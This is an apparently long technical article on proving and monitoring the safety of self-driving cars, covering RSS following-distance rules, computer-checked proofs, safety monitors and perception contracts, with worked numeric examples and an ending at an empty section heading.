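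Where routes cross, one of them usually has priority. A car on the other route is at a safe distance if it could accelerate for the response time, then brake, and still stop before entering the priority route. The car with priority can then drive normally. But even with a green light, it must brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has room to.

RSS applies similar rules to pedestrians, with different numbers. Someone standing on a residential street, with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², could move half a meter before stopping, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. But at a crossing where she has a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the sidewalk. Under RSS, the car is not responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop.

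Besides capping the assumed speed of hidden vehicles, RSS lets a driver assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If the car in front instead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the car behind may not be able to stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for the resulting crash, because the car behind followed the rules and the driver who swerved wasn't in the collision.

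The proof for the full set of rules is weaker than the proof for a single lane. In one lane, a car can avoid hitting the car in front just by following the rules itself. With junctions, lane changes and hidden traffic, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if *everyone* follows the rules. If someone doesn't, and no traffic is hidden, at least one party to any collision must have broken a rule, so a car that broke none isn't responsible.

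### Checking the proof by computer

A written proof can contain a mistake that nobody notices, so *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) restates part of RSS for KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems. In a hybrid system, a computer's separate decisions control continuous motion. Each car in the paper's model can take any acceleration that the rules permit, so the result covers every planner that stays within the rules.

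They proved that two cars traveling in the same direction in one lane never collide if they follow the rules. The proof relies on the fact that, at every moment of the drive, if both cars started braking, the rear one at b and the front one at B, the rear one would stop behind the front one. They also proved that if the cars start any closer than the required gap, some sequence of permitted actions leads to a collision. Both results also hold for cars driving toward each other in one lane.

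Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways rule for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, so the same argument doesn't carry over easily. They also left out tire friction, because including it would give equations of motion that can't be solved with an exact formula.

A real controller has to pick one acceleration at a time, so Strauss and Mitsch showed how to narrow the model down to a specific controller and translate it into Python. They proved that the resulting program can reach only states that the model allows (treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact). In one of their simulations, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started the proper response, and the car hit the one in front. A monitor derived from the proved model raised an alarm at that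 step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. Nobody had proved that controller correct, so the crash gives no reason to doubt the rules. In another simulation, cars driving toward each other stopped much closer together with a response time of 1 second than with 6.

Later work has made such proofs more flexible. *Slow Down, Move Over* assumes that a car accelerates exactly as its controller commands, but *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a train whose acceleration also depends on its position on the track, as it would on a hilly line. The proof assumes only limits on how large this effect is and how quickly it changes along the track. KeYmaera X proves 27 of the 32 statements in the paper's case studies with little or no human help, and checks all the finished proofs in about two minutes on a laptop. *Formal Evidence Generation for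 Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses templates to turn requirements written in ordinary language into formal statements, which software then checks to produce evidence for the safety case's claims. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) addresses a harder problem, proofs for end-to-end steering in conditions where the car has never driven.

### Reachability analysis and the Safety Force Field

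A developer can compute everywhere that other road users could go, instead of using a formula for each type of encounter. Suppose a cyclist rides at 5 m/s and can speed up or slow down by 2 m/s². After one second she will be between 4 and 6 meters farther along, after two seconds between 6 and 14, and after three seconds between about 6 and 24. Reachability analysis calculates such ranges in two dimensions for every road user. A plan passes if the car never enters a place that someone else could occupy at the same time. The ranges grow quickly, so a car that plans far ahead may find hardly any free space.

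The car must avoid contact during the plan and still be able to stay safe when the plan ends. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a safe set, the states that meet the safety requirements now, from a control-invariant set inside it. From every state in a control-invariant set, some available action leads to another state in the set. A car moving at 20 m/s one meter behind a stationary van hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't in any such set. The RSS gap describes a control-invariant set by formula. Strauss and Mitsch point out that their method does the heavy computation before the drive, so the car only has to plug current measurements into a finished formula. Reachability analysis on the road must recompute its ranges as the traffic moves, but it doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of junction.

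NVIDIA's alternative to RSS is the Safety Force Field. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* derives it from one principle: every road user should carry out a safety procedure, or do something just as effective, while there is still time. A safety procedure is a fixed way of coming to a stop. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface* gives the default as braking with the steering held at its current angle, and lists braking while driving straight ahead as another option. The software predicts whether the car would hit another road user if both carried out their procedures. According to NVIDIA, each predicted collision then produces a limit on the car's controls, and the software corrects any command that breaks a limit.

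The Safety Force Field handles lengthwise and sideways movement together. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage in parking lots and on roads without markings, where it may be unclear which direction counts as sideways. RSS has a separate set of definitions for such places. But the Safety Force Field deals only with avoiding obstacles and leaves the rules of the road to other software, so it can't determine who should have yielded at a junction. NVIDIA says it has proved the guarantees mathematically, but like Mobileye, it is describing its own product.

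NVIDIA also builds in margins for delays and imperfections in the car's other software. This blurs the division between the two claims in the safety case, because the check on actions now partly allows for errors in the world model. A developer who also enlarged every object in the model would allow for the same errors twice.

### Brakes and roads that are worse than assumed

The worked example took the rear car's guaranteed braking to be 4 m/s², but a real car can only estimate this number. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list what can reduce it: overheated or wet brakes, worn tires, a downhill slope, ice, or a bend, where steering uses some of the tires' grip. The front car's maximum braking is even harder to estimate, because it depends on that car's tires and brakes and on how hard its driver can press the pedal. The two cars may also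 be on different surfaces. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tire track while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

A developer could use the worst possible values everywhere. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded while its test fleet used RSS, calculate that this would require a gap of more than half a kilometer when both cars are traveling at 25 m/s, with the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface. Other drivers won't tolerate that gap on a summer day. Using likely values instead would shorten it, but the proof would then rest on assumptions that are sometimes false.

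Their solution is to divide the operational design domain into many smaller ones, such as "dry, flat pavement" or "possible ice on a hill." Each has firm limits on braking, and RSS gives a following distance that is proved safe within those limits. The car estimates which domain it is in and switches when conditions change. It can use indirect clues, for instance by switching to an icy domain before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather. It might also brake lightly now and then to test its grip.

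Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty remains. They have moved it into the choice of domain, so the proof holds only if the car has picked the right one. The world model must now get the road's grip right. A loss of grip is easy to miss because it may cause no visible change. A gap that was ample on dry asphalt becomes too short when the tires reach ice, even if the model has both cars' positions right.

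Koopman and colleagues' second finding is a flaw in the formula itself, which better measurement would not fix. The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed minimum, but they considered a rear car with better brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can approve a case in which the rear car would have to pass through the front car and then stop behind it.

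If the two braking figures in the worked example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a gap of zero. But after the half-second response time, the rear car is moving at 21 m/s and the front car at 18. By the time their speeds match, the rear car has gained 1.9 meters, so it will hit the front car if the initial gap was smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases. The KeYmaera X proof doesn't contradict them, because Strauss and Mitsch list the same assumption about braking among the conditions of their theorem. A computer can confirm that the theorem follows from its conditions, but a person still has to notice when a real vehicle, such as a truck with poor brakes, doesn't meet them.

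### Who chooses the limits

Each limit in RSS is a compromise between caution and keeping traffic moving. If the front car might stop instantly, a driver has to treat every moving car as a parked one, and normal traffic becomes impossible. If the limit on the front car's braking is low, cars can follow closely, but more real drivers will brake harder than the proof assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits. They note that a self-driving car may need different limits from a human driver, since it usually responds faster and brakes more effectively.

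This answers part of the complaint that RSS makes cars too timid, but it also shows how much the required gap depends on the parameter values. With a response time of 0.1 seconds and guaranteed braking of 8 m/s², the gap in the worked example shrinks from 40.4 meters to 2.5 meters. The same theorem applies to both gaps, but few people would feel safe with a car 2.5 meters behind them at 45 miles per hour.

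The main industry standard on such assumptions is IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022 and still lists as active. It sets out a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do in a number of traffic scenarios. Anyone developing a safety model such as RSS has to consider them. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard therefore covers only some of the assumptions behind the second claim in the safety case.

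A companion document, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, explains how developers can apply the assumptions and find suitable values or ranges for them. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds more scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The working group then had eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and NVIDIA, but not Mobileye. Regulators attended occasionally as observers, so at least in this group they have not taken the leading role that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for them. The companies that have to follow the assumptions vote on them.

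### Not to blame, but still in a crash

Suppose a car is following at the required gap of 40.4 meters when a boulder falls onto the road, and the car in front hits it and stops instantly. In the worst case that the rules permit, the following car speeds up to 21 m/s before it responds, brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the wreck at 14 m/s (32 miles per hour). Its passengers are in a serious crash even though it kept the required gap and responded as required. If the car can brake harder than its guaranteed minimum, the fifth rule requires it to do so. At 8 m/s², it would stop 2.6 meters short of the wreck.

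A dispute in 2024 centered on the difference between not *causing* crashes and not *having* them. Manheim (2024) argued, in a post now titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, that engineers could build a provably safe car from existing parts. They would start with low-level software already proved free of certain bugs, and use ordinary reliability engineering to find out how often the sensors fail. They would put simpler, provable code around the neural network that drives the car, to block any action RSS forbids. The post originally stated that if all cars followed RSS, they would *have* accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

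One critic called this plainly false, because the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road layout even with every sensor working, or an obstruction might force cars out of their lanes. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and listed exceptions such as pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. The critic still thought that RSS would allow reckless driving near pedestrians, since a car could rely on false assumptions about them. Manheim replied that on a residential street the pedestrian has priority and the car must be able to stop before reaching her. The RSS paper offers support for both views, because it includes that rule but also lets a car drive at normal speed past someone waiting at a red light.

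Another commenter asked who causes a crash when a car slides on an oily road. If a saboteur poured the oil, the saboteur did, but a truck might have spilled it by accident, or the road might instead be icy because the city hadn't salted it. The commenter also worried about incentives, since a company can avoid liability for a crash by proving it was someone else's fault. In defense, Manheim argued that no driver can prevent every collision, and that safety on shared roads comes from each participant following rules that minimize foreseeable dangers. That is a reasonable standard for assigning blame, but the RSS proof doesn't include an estimate of how often these cars will hit people without being at fault, which a pedestrian deciding whether to welcome them would also want to know.

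The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected on broader grounds. A car has to recognize unfamiliar things as unfamiliar to be safe around them, and Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that it will. He also asked how the car would predict the movements of toddlers, deer and kangaroos. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved" and suggested speaking of provable safety "modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and renamed the post. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* finds a similar pattern in the research it reviews. Methods for handling physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for handling unfamiliar situations rely heavily on testing.

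Another commenter doubted that the provable code could work, because either it would restrict the car too much for it to drive well, or nobody could prove that the actions it allowed were safe. Manheim thought that in most situations the code would only have to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check. The formula and the KeYmaera X proof support this for following another car. It is less certain for lane changes and junctions, because the computer-checked proof doesn't cover them.

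Manheim was defending a more general approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave, a specification states what the system must not do, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. Here, "world model" does not mean the car's own description of the street at a given moment. The table applies the three parts to RSS.

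| Part | In RSS | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model of how the surroundings behave | Equations of motion, with limits on response time, acceleration and braking | Whether real roads, brakes and people stay within the limits |
| Specification | The car never causes a crash, as the rules define it | How often the car will be in crashes it didn't cause |
| Verifier | A written proof, with KeYmaera X for two cars in one lane | Computer-checked proofs for the remaining rules |

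All three parts take the current gap and speeds from the car's own world model, so the proof can't reveal an error in them.

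## Monitors and the choice of model they rely on

A developer who can't prove that a learned planner will always keep a safe following distance can add a monitor, which checks each planned action against the safety rules and replaces any action that breaks them. The monitor's code can be short enough to verify. But the monitor also needs the positions of other road users, and most of the difficulty in designing one is deciding where to get that information.

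### How a monitor takes over

Engineers in other industries have long used this arrangement. *Certified Control*, a 2020 paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, mostly at MIT, gives the example of the Boeing 777. The 777's main controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses control laws from the older, simpler 747 to keep the aircraft within that plane's limits.

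The general version of this idea is the Simplex architecture. Designers first work out a recovery region, the set of states from which a simple, carefully verified controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller stays in charge inside that region, and the simple one takes over at the edge. For the car in the earlier example, following another at 20 m/s, the edge is the RSS gap of 40.4 meters. The planner is free to choose while the gap is larger, say 60 meters, and the monitor starts the proper response when it shrinks to 40.4.

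Conventional control systems can read the machine's state directly from their sensors, but a self-driving car depends on perception for this. Chow and colleagues point out that Simplex backs up the controller but not perception.

They want a monitor to be verifiable, which means small and simple; "honest," intervening only when the planned action is a real risk; and "sound," keeping the car safe in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor can't have all three properties. A monitor could be sound just by never letting the car move, or honest just by never intervening, but snow makes it hard to be both. If a monitor brakes whenever a few laser pulses bounce back from nearby, it will brake for snowflakes, but if it waits for many, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that filters out the snow would solve this problem, but would probably make the monitor too complex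 to verify.

### Four places to get a model

| The monitor's model | Perception errors it can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | None | Anything missing from the model is missing from the check |
| A second learned model | Errors that only the first model contains | Errors in both models, and false alarms when they differ harmlessly |
| One model built from several perception systems | Errors in one system that the others correct | Errors common to the systems, or introduced when software combines them |
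| A crude model from conventional sensing | Obstacles straight ahead that learned perception missed | Hazards outside a narrow domain, and needless or abrupt braking |

A monitor that shares the planner's model, such as RSS, can still prevent many crashes, because it catches every plan that is unsafe in that model.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a separate model for the monitor adds little unless the car compares the two models. If they disagree, either could be wrong. *The Safety Shell* warns that different perception systems disagree in many ways that don't matter, and that these disagreements can make the car switch to its backup and stop. For instance, one system might place a parked van 30 centimeters farther left than the other does, although the car would pass it safely in either case.

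Combining the systems into one model avoids such disagreements but adds another possible source of error. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never determined her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They say that better methods are now in use but that nobody knows how to assure them.

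### When the monitor doesn't know the plan

A monitor with its own sensors and its own model can also undo a good decision. Suppose a car 1.9 meters wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 meters wide, which leaves 0.8 meters on each side. A cyclist ahead takes up the 0.8 meters on the right. To avoid brushing against her, the planner moves the car 1.5 meters to the left, so its left side is 0.7 meters over the line, in an empty lane. An independent lane-keeping monitor, whose camera detects only lane markings, then steers the car back into its lane, toward the cyclist.

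Perception and the planner both worked, and the monitor met its specification. The specification was wrong because it defined staying in the lane as always the safe action.

An integrated monitor would find the cyclist in the planner's world model and let the car keep its distance. But it would also share the planner's errors. If the model wrongly showed the next lane as empty, the monitor would let the car move into traffic. A compromise is to give the independent monitor a simple sensor that detects objects beside the car, without having to recognize what they are, and forbid the monitor to steer toward them.

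Emergency braking has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it may trigger when the main system was already planning to avoid the obstacle another way. They recommend developing all the layers together, so that differences between them don't cause unnecessary stops. This makes the monitor less independent, and *The Safety Shell* lists "intertwined development" of the normal and safety models as a risk. For example, two teams that share training data may produce models with the same blind spot.

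### Emergency braking and its narrow domain

Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars already have, is the most familiar monitor with a crude model. A radar measures the distance to the object ahead and how fast the car is closing on it, and conventional software brakes when a collision is near. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance for such a system within a "micro-ODD," a small part of the operational design domain, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph." They take the term from Koopman, Osyk and Weast, who divided the domain this way to get firm limits on braking.

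Many crashes happen outside that micro-ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Some harm involves no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders, and a braking system can't prevent these by stopping the car.

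Even for a forward collision, there is a tradeoff between braking too often and braking too late. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 meters to stop. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 20 meters away, to be surer that it is real, the car will hit it at about 9 m/s (20 miles per hour). That is much better than hitting it at full speed, but Chow and colleagues don't count a monitor as sound if it only reduces the severity of a crash it could have prevented.

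The narrow domain arguably matters less than it seems. Crashes have many causes, but in the last second the car can do little except brake or swerve, so the monitor doesn't need to determine how the danger arose. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this could justify a set of simple monitors, provided the developer can show that the monitors always choose the right response.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having several emergency systems, each for a different micro-ODD. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the brakes. On a highway, cameras with conventional image-processing software could look farther ahead, and the car could respond by slowing down. A selector would decide which system was active, and if it chose the highway system in dense traffic, the car would have the wrong protection. In July 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby thought it conceivable that a selector could work without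 machine learning. By October, they expected that the selector would probably need machine learning, but for a task simple enough that testing and careful training might provide adequate assurance.

In 2024, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, finalized a rule (FMVSS No. 127) that requires emergency braking in all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The systems that the American Automobile Association tested met only a lower, voluntary standard, so those results may understate what cars built to the new rule can do.

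### Three layers, as in a nuclear plant

Bloomfield and Rushby divide systems that contain AI by what their monitors depend on. In an "assuredly guarded" system, the monitor uses no machine learning, either to perceive its surroundings or to choose a response. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is one example, because a conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the monitor relies on machine learning. A self-driving car whose monitor checks plans against a learned world model is in this category, no matter how carefully engineers have verified the checking code.

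Sometimes a developer can move a vehicle from one class to the other by changing its job. A shuttle bus on its own track doesn't have to recognize cyclists and delivery vans, so a simple monitor may be enough. A robotaxi on city streets doesn't have that option, and the proposed design for this case is based on nuclear power plants. A nuclear plant has a control system that runs it efficiently, a limitation system that brings it back if it drifts toward the edge of its normal range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

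In the car, the main driving system takes the place of the control system, a second learned system focused on safety takes the place of the limitation system, and conventional emergency braking takes the place of the shutdown system. Suppose a cardboard box is in the road. The main system recognizes it and prepares to drive over it. The emergency braking system can't identify it and would brake hard at the last moment. But the safety system, which also treats the box as an unknown object, has already made the car change lanes.

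The developer then needs to show only that the safety system makes emergency braking rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate. This is a much weaker claim than that a neural network is safe, but it still requires the safety system's perception to differ from the main system's. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying the failure rates of two learned systems, because scenes that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

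They compare eight arrangements and count only the four that include a conventional backup as assured. That assurance extends only to the hazards the backup can detect. If both learned systems miss a cyclist approaching from the side at a junction, a backup that relies on forward radar won't detect her either. They acknowledge that the developer of a self-driving car would have to justify this coverage carefully.

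### Certified control

Chow and colleagues try to avoid having to choose between a crude monitor and an unverifiable one by requiring the main system to justify its proposed action with evidence. The main system sends the monitor a certificate containing the action, selected sensor readings as evidence, and, if necessary, an explanation of what the readings show. Each sensor cryptographically signs its readings, so the main system can choose which ones to send but can't invent or alter them. The monitor checks the evidence and, if it is insufficient, blocks the action.

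This works because finding evidence is usually harder than checking it. To show that the road ahead is clear, the main system selects lidar points after filtering out those that it attributes to snow. Each remaining point shows that a laser pulse traveled to that spot without hitting anything on the way. The monitor then makes these checks:

1. The points lie beyond the car's stopping distance.
2. They span the whole width and height of the lane.
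3. They include points from every row of the lidar scan that falls within the lane.
4. No horizontal gap between them is wider than a set limit.

If the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the branch's points, this leaves a gap and the certificate fails, so the monitor doesn't need to recognize branches or snow.

Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a 16-row lidar. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way was clear. They then used plastic cables to simulate branches and set the filter so that it wrongly removed them, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The lidar monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that produces the certificate, although 2,064 of those are in general-purpose libraries. A certificate is about 3 kilobytes,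 and the monitor checks it in tens of milliseconds.

Their second certificate concerns lane markings. The main system submits a camera image and its estimate of where the lane lines are. The monitor first checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses simple image processing to check that they match bright lines or edges in the image. On recordings from cars using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several errors in lane detection, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. Chow and colleagues don't report what share of all errors the monitor caught. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, and a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than 5 meters in that time. They say the code would need to be faster for real use.

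The monitor also rejected correct lane lines when paint had faded or other cars hid the markings. An image can be misleading even if the lines in it look right. A Tesla apparently mistook a bright band of sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line and steered toward the barrier. A third certificate therefore adds lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and the other on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the pair. But it relied on the main system's estimate of where the ground was, so an error in that estimate could have caused errors in both the main system and the monitor.

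Certified control catches mistakes that the main system makes in interpreting its sensors, but not gaps in what the sensors record. For example, a parking barrier can fall between two rows of the lidar scan and not be recorded. The size of the permitted gap also limits which obstacles the monitor can rule out. With the setting that Chow and colleagues describe, it can rule out any obstacle at least 90 centimeters wide at 96 meters, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. That includes a car, but not a motorcycle. The lidar certificate also doesn't cover traffic that is about to cross the car's path, though Chow and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules for this.

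### Synergistic Redundancy

A car doesn't need to know what an object is to avoid hitting it. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates detecting that an obstacle exists from deciding whether it is a car, a person or something else. Neural networks usually do both at once, so doubt about an object's type can make it disappear from the car's world model. The paper cites the same researchers' earlier survey of fatal collisions involving automated driving. In every case, investigators had established or suspected a failure to detect that an obstacle existed.

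The design has a mission layer, which is a complete learned driving system, and a safety layer, which contains only software that engineers can analyze. The safety layer groups lidar points into obstacles by their geometry and compares them with the mission layer's list. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the safety layer brakes. If the missing obstacle poses no immediate risk, the safety layer only reports it, so that the mission layer can check for it again. This reporting makes the monitor partly integrated, but the monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on the mission layer's help.

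Because the geometric method is simple, Bansal and colleagues can calculate when it is certain to work. With the lidar in their simulator, it always detects an obstacle of height y meters at a distance of x meters if

> y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

They use a height of 0.75 meters for the back of a sedan, which the method is therefore sure to detect within 21.2 meters. They subtract a safety margin of 0.1 meters, leaving a stopping distance D of 21.1 meters. If the car brakes at a = 7.5 m/s² after a computing delay of L = 0.01 seconds, its highest safe speed is

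> v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD) ≈ 17.7 m/s (40 miles per hour)

The limit depends heavily on the obstacle's height. For an obstacle 30 centimeters high, such as a person lying in the road, the same formulas guarantee detection only within about 9 meters, and the safe speed falls to 11.5 m/s (26 miles per hour). The delay matters less. In the paper's measurements, the safety layer's two steps took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds, and a total delay of 48 milliseconds would lower the 17.7 m/s limit to 17.4 m/s.

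For the mission layer they used Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. The car approached a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, starting from one of ten distances between 10 and 100 meters. They ran each of the 80 combinations ten times in each of four setups: Apollo alone, the full design, the full design with artificial detection faults, and a mission layer whose software crashed at the start, so that the car braked immediately. Immediate braking was the best response, although in some runs the car started too close for any response to prevent a collision.

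At speeds below the limit, the design with artificial faults performed exactly as well as immediate braking. This supports the calculation, but the test introduced the faults inside the safety layer's own fault-handling software. It therefore shows that the car responds in time to a missed obstacle, but is weaker evidence of how reliably the car would notice a real miss.

Bansal and colleagues' design catches obstacles that the learned system misses, but not wrong predictions of where a pedestrian will walk or bad plans for avoiding an obstacle that both layers have detected. If a deer jumps in front of the car, the safety layer brakes only until the mission layer detects the deer. It then hands back control, even if a collision follows, because it cannot determine whether swerving would be worse.

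Fog can blind the safety layer, and the mission layer too if both use the same lidar. The paper's rule of thumb is to cut the safe speed to a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog, which would reduce 40 miles per hour to 4, about walking pace. The paper also treats false alarms as a nuisance rather than a danger, but a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash.

### Primary-Guardian-Fallback

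Mobileye starts with voting between sensors. Suppose a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and each is used independently to determine whether the car needs to brake. If the car brakes whenever any one of them signals a danger, it will rarely miss a real one, but it will also brake for every false alarm. If it follows the majority, one faulty system can't cause a needless stop or prevent a necessary one.

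A majority vote works only for yes-or-no questions. Three systems that each estimate the shape of the lane ahead may give three different curves, and none of them has a majority. Averaging them could produce a lane that no system had proposed. Mobileye therefore gives the three systems different jobs:

1. The Primary proposes an answer, such as the shape of the lane or a path for the car.
2. The Guardian doesn't propose anything, but checks whether the Primary's answer is valid.
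3. The car follows the Primary if the Guardian approves, and otherwise follows the Fallback, which has worked out its own answer.

For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote. With the camera as Primary and the radar as Guardian, the car uses their answer if they agree. If they disagree, it uses the lidar's answer, which must match one of theirs.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 Mobileye presentation, state the benefit as a theorem. If each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with probability on the order of ε². This is because the car follows a wrong answer only if at least two systems fail. Either the Guardian approves a wrong answer from the Primary, or it rejects the Primary's answer and the Fallback's answer is wrong. In the second case, the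 Primary has also failed if its answer was wrong, and the Guardian has failed if the Primary's answer was right. There are three possible pairs of failures, so the probability is at most 3ε². If each system fails once in a thousand cases, the combination fails at most three times in a million.

The design catches an error in any one system but not an error that two of them share, and the theorem assumes that shared errors happen only by chance. If the Primary and the Guardian both use cameras, low sun might blind both at once. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, Mobileye uses Primary-Guardian-Fallback against rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce. For errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to react to a baby lying in the road, it uses a separate process to eliminate unreasonable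 risks. This division is sensible because voting can't correct a blind spot that all three systems share.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a system BMW sells, the Personal Pilot L3. One channel combines data from all the sensors and normally drives the car, while separate radar, camera and lidar channels each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If two of them find that it isn't, the car switches to a fallback path. In the simplified version that the framework analyzes, all three channels use neural networks, which developers train on separate data so that they are less likely to fail together. By Bloomfield and Rushby's definition, that version is unassuredly guarded. The channels also use a lane estimate, based on a camera and map data, to determine which lane an obstacle is in. The worked example leaves out any uncertainty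 in this estimate, but if the estimate is wrong, all three channels could ignore a vehicle in the car's way.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a conventional backup to learned perception. Several learned perception systems feed a voter. If these systems fail, a separate path with simpler, non-AI algorithms lets the car continue with reduced capability. The backup doesn't share the neural networks' blind spots, but it can protect people only from hazards its own algorithms can detect.

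## Proving safety when perception error stays within a bound

Every world model slightly misjudges the distance to the car ahead, however many sensors it uses. The RSS proof assumes exact distances and speeds, so by itself it doesn't guarantee the safety of a car that measures them imperfectly. A developer can fix this by proving that the car stays safe despite any error up to a stated size. The world model must then keep its errors within that limit.

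### A margin in the following distance

In the earlier example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 meters. Suppose that its perception may be wrong by up to 3 meters about the gap and by up to 1 m/s about the front car's speed, while the car knows its own speed accurately. If the world model puts the front car's speed at 20 m/s, the checker works out the gap it must see as follows:

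1. The front car's true speed is between 19 and 21 m/s. A slower car stops in a shorter distance and so leaves less room behind it, which makes 19 m/s the worst case.
2. From 19 m/s, the front car stops in 19²/(2 × 8) ≈ 22.6 meters instead of 25.
3. The rear car still needs 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 ≈ 65.4 meters to respond and stop, so the true gap must be at least 65.4 − 22.6 = 42.8 meters.
4. The true gap may be 3 meters shorter than the measured one, so the measured gap must be at least 45.8 meters.

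The car starts the proper response when the gap is below 45.8 meters. As long as both errors stay within their limits, any gap the checker accepts is long enough for the front car's real speed, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged.

The margin is 5.4 meters, which the car covers in about a quarter of a second. Only overestimates of the gap or the speed can invalidate the proof. The same error in speed requires a larger margin on faster roads. An error of 1 m/s adds 2.4 meters here, but 3.7 meters if both cars are traveling at 30 m/s.

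The developer can divide the margin differently between gap error and speed error. A measured gap of 45.8 meters would also be enough if perception got only the gap wrong, by 5.4 meters, or only the speed wrong, by 2.3 m/s. A car whose radar measures speed very well can therefore use a camera that is worse at judging distance.

### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, call a requirement of this kind a perception contract. For each true situation, it lists the outputs that perception may give without making the system unsafe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it formally. Let x be the true state, such as the real gap and speeds, and let e stand for conditions such as lighting and weather. Perception's output is h(x, e). A contract M assigns to each x a set of outputs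 M(x) and has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** for every state x and every condition e that the contract covers, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the closed loop, meaning the vehicle, its controller and its surroundings acting on one another, stays safe even if perception outputs any value in M(x) at each step.

If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the vehicle can reach, the real system is safe. Li and colleagues point out that a very crude overestimate of those states is enough to start with, so the argument isn't circular even though the states depend on the vehicle's perception.

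In the following example, M(x) contains every measurement within 3 meters and 1 m/s of the truth, and the four steps above establish correctness. Nobody can prove conformance mathematically because, as Astorga and colleagues explain, no formal description exists of which images a camera could record in a given true situation. They recommend testing the network extensively instead, on images from the field and synthetic images of rare events.

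The permitted error can depend on the situation. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one near the edge and at an angle, so a single limit that is safe for both would be needlessly strict for the first. A contract can also make test drives more informative. If perception misjudges a distance on a dry road, the car may still stop in time, and a tester who watches only for crashes will miss the error. Comparing perception's output with the contract can show that the same error would have caused a crash on a wet road.

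### Lane keeping, starting from the safety rule

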